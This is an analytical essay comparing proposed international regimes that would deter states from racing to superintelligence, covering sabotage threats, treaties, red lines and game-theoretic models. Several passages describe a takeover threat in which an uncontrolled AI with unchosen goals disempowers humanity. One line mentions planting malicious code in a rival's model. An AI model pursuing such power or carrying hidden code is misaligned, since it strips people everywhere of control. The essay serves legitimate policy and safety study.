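# Designing an international deterrence regime for advanced AI development

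## What would an AI deterrence regime be?

An AI deterrence regime is a proposed arrangement in which states keep one another from building superintelligence, or from building it alone and before everyone else. Its members would agree to ban a kind of AI development, watch each other for signs of it, and warn that they would stop or punish anyone who pursued it. No such regime exists, but since early 2025 several groups have published designs for one, drawing on states' experience with nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them.

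Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) counts only strategically important domains, so a system could qualify without matching humans in other domains, such as poetry.

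Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one step below superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since become much earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

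### From a threat to a regime

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from doing something by making them expect to regret it. Deterrence by denial does this by making a project seem unlikely to succeed. If a government believes that its rivals can and will wreck a data centre before the work there is done, the project looks like a waste of money. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm beyond whatever happens to the project itself, such as a trade embargo or the loss of assets abroad. Destroying a data centre can do both, since the state loses the building as well as the project.

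Both kinds depend on what the other side believes. A government must know which act will trigger a response and believe that its rivals are able and willing to carry it out. It must also trust them to leave it alone if it holds back, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to stop.

A deterrence regime exists when several states share an understanding of which actions are forbidden, what will happen to a state that takes them, and how to determine whether a state has done so. This understanding does not have to be written into a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear attack in large part because each expected the other to destroy it in return, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Their arms treaties supplemented that expectation. Proposed regimes for AI range from those based mostly on shared expectations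 to those based mostly on written rules.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it.

A country with AI that outperforms people at research, planning and hacking might gain a military lead that no other country could counter. Some of the worries that Rendall and colleagues collect are that AI might locate an adversary's nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would neutralise the arsenal the adversary relies on for its survival. Experts dispute how realistic this is. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies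 to erase any lead before long. A government deciding whether to act cannot know who is right, and Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack even when the fear is unjustified.

Middle powers, which have significant economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in AI, have a similar worry. Countries such as France, Japan, India and Canada may have little choice but to ally with one of the leaders and hope that whoever wins the race respects their sovereignty.

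The rival might also build a superintelligence that it cannot control. Engineers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour by hand. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical values, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. As Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and nobody can give it a chosen goal by editing the weights. They fear that a system far more capable than people, with goals that nobody picked, could permanently take power from people everywhere, not just in the country that built it. Extinction might follow, either because the system acted to stop people from building competitors or as a side effect of its other actions.

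How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. That is well short of agreement that disaster is coming, but Scher and colleagues argue that governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

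The two fears also make each other worse. A state that is afraid of losing the race has a motive to cut corners on safety, which makes it more likely that somebody loses control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this to argue for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither has reason to keep a promise to hold back. They argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead: both states would prefer that neither raced, and each races only because it doubts the other. If they are right, a regime would work largely by reassuring each state that the other is not racing, and reliable inspection might matter more than heavy penalties. But the argument holds only if leaders believe that winning is itself dangerous. A government confident that it could build superintelligence first and stay in control would see an ordinary prisoner's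 dilemma, and reassurance alone would not stop it from racing.

### Intelligence recursion

Much of the urgency in these proposals comes from the prospect of fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors and those successors design the next generation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "intelligence recursion". AI is already routinely used as an assistant, and Rendall and colleagues describe the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as crucial, but intelligence recursion would go further by automating the research entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If each generation speeds up the next and the gains do not soon level off, the result is what researchers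 call an intelligence explosion.

The important question for deterrence is whether the gap between the leader in AI and everyone else will grow or shrink. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* takes the starkest view, that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. This assumes that rivals cannot steal the leading model and that progress does not hit a limit that lets them catch up. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything in the world. But a state can have reason to worry about a runaway lead without being sure of one, because the decisive period could last only months and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

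### Training, inference, chips and FLOP

AI models need computing power for both training and inference. In training, computers process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights until the results are good. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or do a task. Training a leading model uses thousands of chips at once. A single answer takes far fewer, but serving millions of users takes a great many, as would running 10,000 artificial researchers. An intelligence recursion would therefore need a lot of computing power for inference as well as training.

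Both kinds of work run on specialised chips. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision (a common format for the numbers inside a model). MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the draft treaty, says it has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and make a cluster about the size of one at a well-funded university lab. Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

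A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the standard measure of a model's scale is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 127 years to do that. A thousand of them would need 46 days, or about three months at half speed, the rate Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI, and GPT-4 was the first.

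This is why so many proposals start with hardware. Anyone can copy software in moments, but chips are physical objects that a few companies supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. An outsider has some hope of counting the chips this supply chain produces.

FLOP measures how much computation went into training a model, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Algorithms and data keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. A limit that looks cautious when states sign it can therefore become too loose, even if every state complies.

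### Four proposals

The best-known design is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* introduced in March 2025. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose that rival powers deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project behind it. The aim is to slow AI development and keep it in balance, so that no state pulls far enough ahead to threaten the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the idea's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

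MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, potentially for decades. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published a draft treaty to do this. The United States and China would lead the treaty, other countries would join, and current AI applications would stay in use. The treaty would rely mainly on limits on training and research and on chip inspections, with deterrence as a backstop. It would reserve military force for emergencies or for cases where milder measures have failed.

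A third proposal, from late 2025, also seeks a halt but does not require the superpowers to agree first. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* attributes it to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. Middle powers would form a coalition, restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it, and escalate penalties against anyone who kept pursuing superintelligence, including the United States and China. The coalition is meant to draw states into a verification system like the one in MIRI's draft.

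The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), from 2026, extends MAIM towards shared development. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a small number of secure sites and develop safe AI there on behalf of its members. Both the organisation and its member states would be able to shut down dangerous work, to guard against a rogue state or the organisation itself. France, Britain and the European Union, or any other willing countries, would take the first steps.

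These aims lead to different verdicts on the same event. If a country openly started a very large training run and its rivals saw no bid for dominance in it, MAIM would let the run proceed. MIRI's draft would prohibit the run despite the country's openness, and MSADS would allow it only inside the pooled facilities.

In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a newer plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

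None of these proposals has been implemented. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang maintain that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because each could sabotage the other's projects with relative ease. But the ability to sabotage is only one part of a regime, and states have not agreed on what would provoke sabotage or what would follow it. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In June 2026 ControlAI's founder was still arguing for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026).

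### What a regime would have to supply

Whichever of these aims it served, a regime would need a line that states must not cross, a way to detect crossings, a response to them, a way to make decisions, and reasons for states to join.

The line separates forbidden development from the rest, and a government has to be able to tell when it is about to cross it. A FLOP limit is precise but tracks danger only roughly. "A bid for dominance" is closer to what states fear, but two governments could disagree about whether the same data centre amounted to one. Detection has to come early enough to leave time to act, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles. The response has to hurt or hinder the violator enough to matter without starting the war that the regime is supposed to prevent.

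Evidence of a secret project will rarely be complete, so someone has to decide doubtful cases. Under MAIM, each state would judge for itself, while MIRI's draft gives the task to a council on which the United States and China would have to agree. Finally, states need reasons to join and to stay. Members give up the chance to be first to build an extraordinarily powerful technology, and a country that stays outside might be safer because of their restraint without accepting any limits itself. The country that believes it is ahead will probably have the strongest incentive to refuse.

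## Can the threat of sabotage deter states without a treaty?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is attractive because it might deter states without a treaty. A country that leads in AI can refuse to sign one, but if rivals can sabotage its data centres anyway, fear of this might restrain it before any agreement is reached.

### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the fear that a state will use superintelligence to dominate others or will lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a loss of control would threaten even the state's allies. They think that how fast the state could invent and field new weapons would matter more for dominance than any particular weapon, because a rival that countered one would soon face the next.

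Rivals would therefore not wait for the result. In an example from Hendrycks and Khoja, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, which would have strong reason to stop the project while it still could.

A rival state would also have the means to sabotage AI development. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs "remarkably lax", and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and money that a developer would otherwise put into AI.

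If these claims hold, a state gains very little by bidding for dominance. It pays for a project that its rivals then sabotage, and is left with damaged infrastructure and angrier rivals. It would do better to hold back, or to bargain over rules that bind everyone.

MAIM's proponents call this arrangement the default because nobody has to set it up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper presents MAIM as the existing state of affairs, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* its proponents wrote that "we expect it will become the default regime". The prediction is easier to defend than the claim that the regime already exists. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the American research organisation RAND sees little sign that Washington or Beijing yet thinks in these terms.

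Deterrence by sabotage could turn violent if states do nothing to stabilize it. They might strike too early because of poor intelligence, or hide their projects and alarm each other further. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and present MAIM's proposals as a way to replace "unstructured preemption" with something more stable.

One of those proposals is that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. For AI, Delaney suggests that a government in favour of such a balance would build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. It would also stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what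 it was doing and intervene with a cyberattack instead of a missile. The weaker cybersecurity would also make its models easier to steal.

States would also discuss which projects they would sabotage, and set out an escalation ladder so that a mild response could come before a severe one. Over time they would add transparency, for example by verifying the location of chips and letting AI systems help to inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The superpowers negotiated the ABM Treaty rather than trust each other to stay exposed to attack, and the United States later withdrew from it. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that Russian worries about the withdrawal and about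 American missile defence appear to have encouraged new weapons that missile defences cannot stop, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so nobody has to act as long as nobody attacks. MAIM depends on pre-emption, which means a state has to attack a project before the project has harmed anyone, based on what it thinks the project will become. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

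Strictly, most of these attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, uses "preemptive" only for a strike meant to land before an enemy's own, and "preventive" for fighting sooner because fighting later looks worse. Attacking a data centre that might produce something dangerous in a year or two would be preventive, which requires much better foresight from a government than preemption does.

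*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would reach their targets. Nuclear weapons are also hard to lose control of, and both sides understand the whole situation. Wildeford and Delaney judge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fails four of these conditions and find the other three doubtful.

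Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this list judges MAIM by standards meant for retaliation. A state that only wants to stop a project does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They are right about both, but they also want states to use early, mild sabotage to signal rising discomfort. A state will struggle to do that while keeping the attack deniable, because a rival that mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault will miss the signal.

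The other conditions matter for pre-emption too. Rivals must detect a dangerous project in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in *AI Frontiers*, argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Their sabotage must also work, and the state they threaten must know what would provoke it.

### A toy model of the decision to race

A small calculation shows what the threat has to achieve. The numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters. Let s be the chance that a state's project survives sabotage, and V the value of the prize if it does. If the sabotage succeeds, the state loses the project, worth L, and may suffer a further penalty, P. Let R be the value of restraint, meaning what the state has if it does not race. It races if

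sV − (1 − s)(L + P) > R

which is the same as saying that it races if s is greater than (R + L + P) / (V + L + P). With V = 100 and L = 10 throughout, the threshold moves as follows.

| Case | P | R | The state races if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs only the project | 0 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Rivals add a penalty | 50 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Restraint costs as much as being sabotaged | 0 | −10 | 0 |
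| Restraint costs as much, and rivals add a penalty | 50 | −10 | 0.31 |
| Restraint brings larger benefits | 0 | 45 | 0.50 |

In the first case, rivals have to convince the state that its project has less than about one chance in seven of surviving. That is hard for hackers and saboteurs to achieve, and the threshold is so low because the prize is large compared with the cost of the project. A penalty worth half the prize helps, but it is difficult to make up for weak sabotage with penalties. If the state thought its project had a 90% chance of surviving, rivals would need a penalty of 840, more than eight times the prize.

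Making restraint more attractive can be more efficient than threatening punishment. Raising R, the payoff from restraint, from 5 to 45 lifts the threshold to one half. Rivals would need a penalty of 80 to get the same result from punishment alone, because the state suffers the penalty only when sabotage succeeds but gets the benefits of restraint whether or not sabotage would have succeeded.

R can also fall far below zero. A state that expects its rival to win while it holds back might value restraint at −100. A penalty of 90 or less would then not deter it, even if sabotage were certain to succeed. To be deterred, a state therefore needs to believe that its rival is holding back too.

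### Would the threat work?

The table's third case is an objection that Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised in March 2025. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that halting one's own AI development would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". On this view, the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop, because it would lose its programme either way.

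Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals made their most serious threats conditional on an intelligence recursion, the state might choose less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research. And if it ignored warnings and demands for talks, other states would learn its intentions. All of this may be true, but it shows only that threats can slow and shape a race, not that they can deter one. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it faced such a response, but their doubt depends on penalties beyond the loss of the project.

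A better answer to RAND is that restraint need not mean giving up AI. If rivals object only to an intelligence recursion, a state that holds back keeps its AI companies and most of what they earn, so R stays well above −L. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis gives a reason to doubt that rivals could keep the line so narrow. A developer that sets out to build the best AI programmer also gets a better AI researcher, whether or not it wanted one. A line broad enough to be safe might therefore rule out much of ordinary AI progress, and RAND's objection gets stronger as the line gets broader.

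Another dispute is over how much damage sabotage would do. MIRI argues that it would mostly cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies from site to site and belongs to many organisations, and an operator that noticed an attack could turn off the power. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects, but neither side's AI development stopped, though he concedes this is a limited sample. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

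Hendrycks and Khoja point out that AI hardware is highly concentrated and would take a long time to protect. Delaney adds that an attacker might make a model's owner afraid to trust it with military work by hiding malicious code in it, or merely claiming to have done so. These arguments give good reason to think that determined rivals could slow a project down today, but weaker reason to think they could stop one for good, especially since a state that took the threat seriously would start to harden and disperse its facilities.

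In the toy model, sabotage has to be much more reliable to deter a state that can rebuild and try again. Suppose a project has a 12% chance of surviving. A single attempt is worth 12 − 8.8 = 3.2, less than the 5 from restraint, so the state holds back. If it can rebuild after an attack and try once more on the same terms, the plan is worth about 6.0, so the state races.

Rivals must also be willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous, and China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. The United States could reinforce their fear of war by hardening its data centres, concealing its progress and committing itself in advance to massive retaliation.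 Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear understandings between the two sides.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotaging such a bid is self-defence. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a government can believe it has every right to attack and still be too afraid of the consequences. Mueller argues that an attack below a certain threshold would carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, though where that threshold lies is uncertain. He also notes that small, deniable attacks may achieve less. The attacks a rival would be most willing to carry out are therefore the ones a determined developer could best withstand. An escalation ladder eases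 this problem by letting a state show its resolve in small steps, but does not remove it.

Leaders may also not see the danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and that it could probably steal an American model. A state that can steal its rival's best model has less need to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that spies and cyber commands will prepare for sabotage anyway because that is their job. The point about preparation is convincing, but it is little evidence that a president or a party leader would order an attack. Delaney also finds influential people in China more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

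MIRI also objects that the plan is circular. MAIM's proponents say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't detect, and without inspections it might detect very little. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can begin with each state's own spies and saboteurs and develop into verification later. This solves the problem if espionage works well enough at the start, which is plausible because lab security is currently poor. But the approach would fail if labs tightened security before states agreed on inspections.

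Their broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring, since bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states with or without it. That is fair, and critics therefore have to compare MAIM with a tense race rather than with peace. But the reply does not settle whether MAIM would make the race less tense. Mazarr thinks that open threats would put both sides on a hair trigger, with each studying the other's AI programme for signs of the critical moment. He adds that rivals would feel pressure to strike early, because a state that reached superintelligence before they struck could stop them from striking at all.

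Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but breaking the estimate into steps is useful because a reader who doubts any one of them can see how much that weakens the conclusion.

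Even without a treaty, the threat of sabotage could plausibly slow a race, make it more expensive and make states somewhat more cautious. To deter a determined state, rivals would need either heavy penalties or a way to make restraint tolerable. Making restraint tolerable is very hard without an agreement, because a state that holds back has to know that the others are doing the same.

### Preventive war and promises that nobody can enforce

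If a state's threats fail, it must still decide whether to attack. The theory of preventive war explains why it might attack even when both sides would be better off with a deal.

Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100. If they fought today, the weaker state could expect to win 50 and lose 20 in the fighting, for a net gain of 30. Once its rival has superintelligence, it could expect to win only 5, which is less than it would lose by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever the rival offered. The rival could promise it 40 to keep the peace, which would leave both better off than a war today. But nothing would make the rival keep that promise after the shift in power, so the weaker state may fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

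Superintelligence would be an extreme case. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand to bind itself afterwards, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work on it. One idea is to train the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. The United States might not want to bind itself so tightly, and China would have to believe that the rule existed and would hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise consider preventive war especially plausible where a state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

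The speed of the shift matters a great deal. If the weaker state's expected share fell only from 50 to 45 in a year, war would still be worth 25 to it, and the rival would have to keep offering at least that much. The cost of war matters too. If the war might go nuclear and cost the weaker state 60, fighting would be worth less than nothing to it even today.

Fearon builds his case on that last point. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so North Korea, with 7% of the population of the United States, is quite secure against invasion. To overcome this deterrent, a country with AGI would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the enemy could make it harder by using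 decoys or hiding more weapons. The enemy could also get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs across the border, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon concludes that even a large lead in AI would not justify panic or preventive attacks.

If Fearon is right, MAIM becomes easier to sustain because states are easier to deter from pursuing a smaller prize. In the toy model, lowering V from 100 to 30 raises the first threshold from 0.14 to about 0.38. But MAIM also becomes harder to sustain, because rivals who don't expect a leader to dominate them have less reason to risk a war over its data centres. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone, so his argument doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI.

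Governments may not believe Mueller in any case. He stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, whatever it can actually do, and he cites Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks the most dangerous time would be a long period before AGI arrives, when states can't judge each other's progress. She suggests a faster and more open race might be safer, but Miles Brundage, also in the volume, fears that speed would lead developers to cut corners on safety.

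According to Mueller, a leading state can try to avert a preventive attack by protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals. Protection and retaliation would undermine MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable and rivals being willing to strike. Reassurance is the only method that both a nervous leading state and a nervous rival could welcome.

### Coercion towards mutual gain

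Threats and reassurance can also work together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the strategic picture they attribute to supporters of racing, which they model as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. These numbers only rank the outcomes, but they can be used for illustration. Suppose the risk of sabotage lowers the payoff of any state that races by 1.5. Racing alone now brings 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the other side races, racing still brings 0.5 while holding back brings nothing, so each state still needs reassurance that the other will hold back.

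The threat has turned the prisoner's dilemma into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. A moderate threat therefore makes cooperation possible, but states still need inspections or other reassurance to achieve it. A loss of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did, but would require much stronger sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and suggests that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could also create the conditions for cooperation as they accumulate.

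The engineer Eric Drexler takes the combination of pressure and shared benefit furthest in *Coercive Cooperation*. He assigns two great powers a payoff of +95 each if both settle for secure defences. If one dominates the other, the winner gets +100 and the loser −100. If both try for dominance, each gets an unpredictable outcome between those extremes. Winning is therefore worth only 5 points more than cooperating. In the toy model, a state with R at 95 and no penalty would race only if its project had a better than 95% chance of surviving.

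Drexler thinks states overlook the cooperative outcome because they assume that lasting defensive security is technically impossible. He argues that advanced AI could make it possible by designing and building defensive systems on an enormous scale, along with ways to check that they are purely defensive. Distrust and military institutions organised around winning would still be obstacles, so a state that saw the opportunity should press its rival to cooperate, through diplomacy and by pointing to the dangers of an uncontrolled arms race. Cooperation would also serve the rival's interests, and some of the rival's own officials would probably agree.

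He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to respond to disobedience in a way that also hurts the threatening state, so the other side may not believe it. A warning describes what a state's interests would lead it to do anyway, such as "If you invade us, we will fight." Much of the disagreement over MAIM is about whether announcing sabotage in advance is a warning or a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it a warning, because they think a state that sabotages a bid for dominance is only defending itself. The critics think sabotage is so dangerous to the attacker that announcing it is a threat, and that other states would have reason to doubt it.

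The secure defences in *Coercive Cooperation* depend on very capable AI that people can steer, and the most dangerous part of the race may come before anyone has it. In setting its payoffs, the paper also assumes that governments care mainly about security and material wealth. Drexler admits in a footnote that the small gap between payoffs of 95 and 100 may undervalue the satisfaction governments would get from crushing an adversary.

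### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes that instead of threatening each other, the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and explain their policies openly enough to make the commitment more believable. Each would closely monitor the other's programme and invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, they would make their societies harder to hurt, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice at recovering from disasters. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

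The plan depends on a forecast of how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and its discoveries might then take years to produce a real advantage. On this view, no single moment would let one country seize control, and a series of separate harms is more likely, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Bombing a rival's data centres would not help much against such harms.

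RAND researchers developed the approach further in 2026. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. In July, RAND published an argument that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the disruption it causes. If leaders believed that, they would have less reason to race and less reason to attack a country that was winning.

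This programme and MAIM conflict directly on data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could cripple it. Under MAIM, rivals would take these measures as evidence of a bid for dominance. The measures would also make it harder for inspectors to confirm that a country was keeping to an agreement. A government could combine some parts of the two plans, such as better intelligence and regular talks, but it can't both shield its projects from attack and leave them exposed as a guarantee of good behaviour.

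Mazarr's plan doesn't require anyone to start a war on ambiguous evidence, which is an advantage if AI advances as gradually as he expects. The plan would suit an intelligence recursion that took months much less well, because a promise not to attack is hard to keep when the other side may soon be out of reach. Resilience also gives a country no way to stop a rival from building an AI that nobody can control. Mazarr would respond to that danger with early warning, alignment work and recovery plans, which are useful against accidents that a society can survive.

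## Where would the forbidden line be drawn?

A regime that forbade only superintelligence would act too late, because by then its owner might be too powerful to punish, or nobody might control it. Every proposal therefore forbids some earlier step. In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis sets three conditions for such a red line: nobody can reach the unwanted result without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and states can explain it clearly to one another. Designers have suggested drawing the line at an activity, stages in the automation of research, an amount of computing, or a measured level of capability. None of these fully meets all three conditions.

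The best place to draw the line depends partly on which danger a state fears most. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which a country a week ahead of its rivals would gain supremacy. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. A state that mainly fears domination therefore cares about the gap between countries, while one that mainly fears losing control of AI needs an absolute limit, because two rivals advancing side by side could both build AI that neither can control.

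### Intelligence recursion

MAIM's main example of a red line is an intelligence recursion. A state would cross the line when a large fleet of AI systems began to design the next generation without people directing the work. Most uses of AI would not cross it. For example, a company could serve millions of customers and let AI write its code without provoking anyone.

Abecassis objects that the line comes too late. Once a state has AI systems that can carry out a recursion, very little separates acceptable use from a decisive advantage, so the breakout time (how long rivals have to stop a state that decides to break the rules) could be extremely short. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, leaving plenty of time for sabotage. But rivals would use up some of that time confirming that a recursion was under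 way. If the recursion took six months and spies needed four to be sure of it, two months would remain for warnings, mild sabotage and anything more severe.

A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. A lab might hand its AI systems the coding, then the experiments, then the choice of what to study, while employees approved each decision. The research would not be fully autonomous, but approvals that took a few seconds would hardly slow it down. It might be better to base the test on how much the people contribute or how fast the research is moving, but both are matters of degree.

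### How close is the recursion line?

No developer had reported a full recursion by autumn 2026, though AI was already doing much of the work. In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But at the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so a rival government would have to work out which account to believe.

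The 88% figure would also make a poor threshold. It counts changes to code, but one decision about what to study can matter more than a thousand edits. A company could also stay under such a limit by asking an engineer to make a token contribution to every change.

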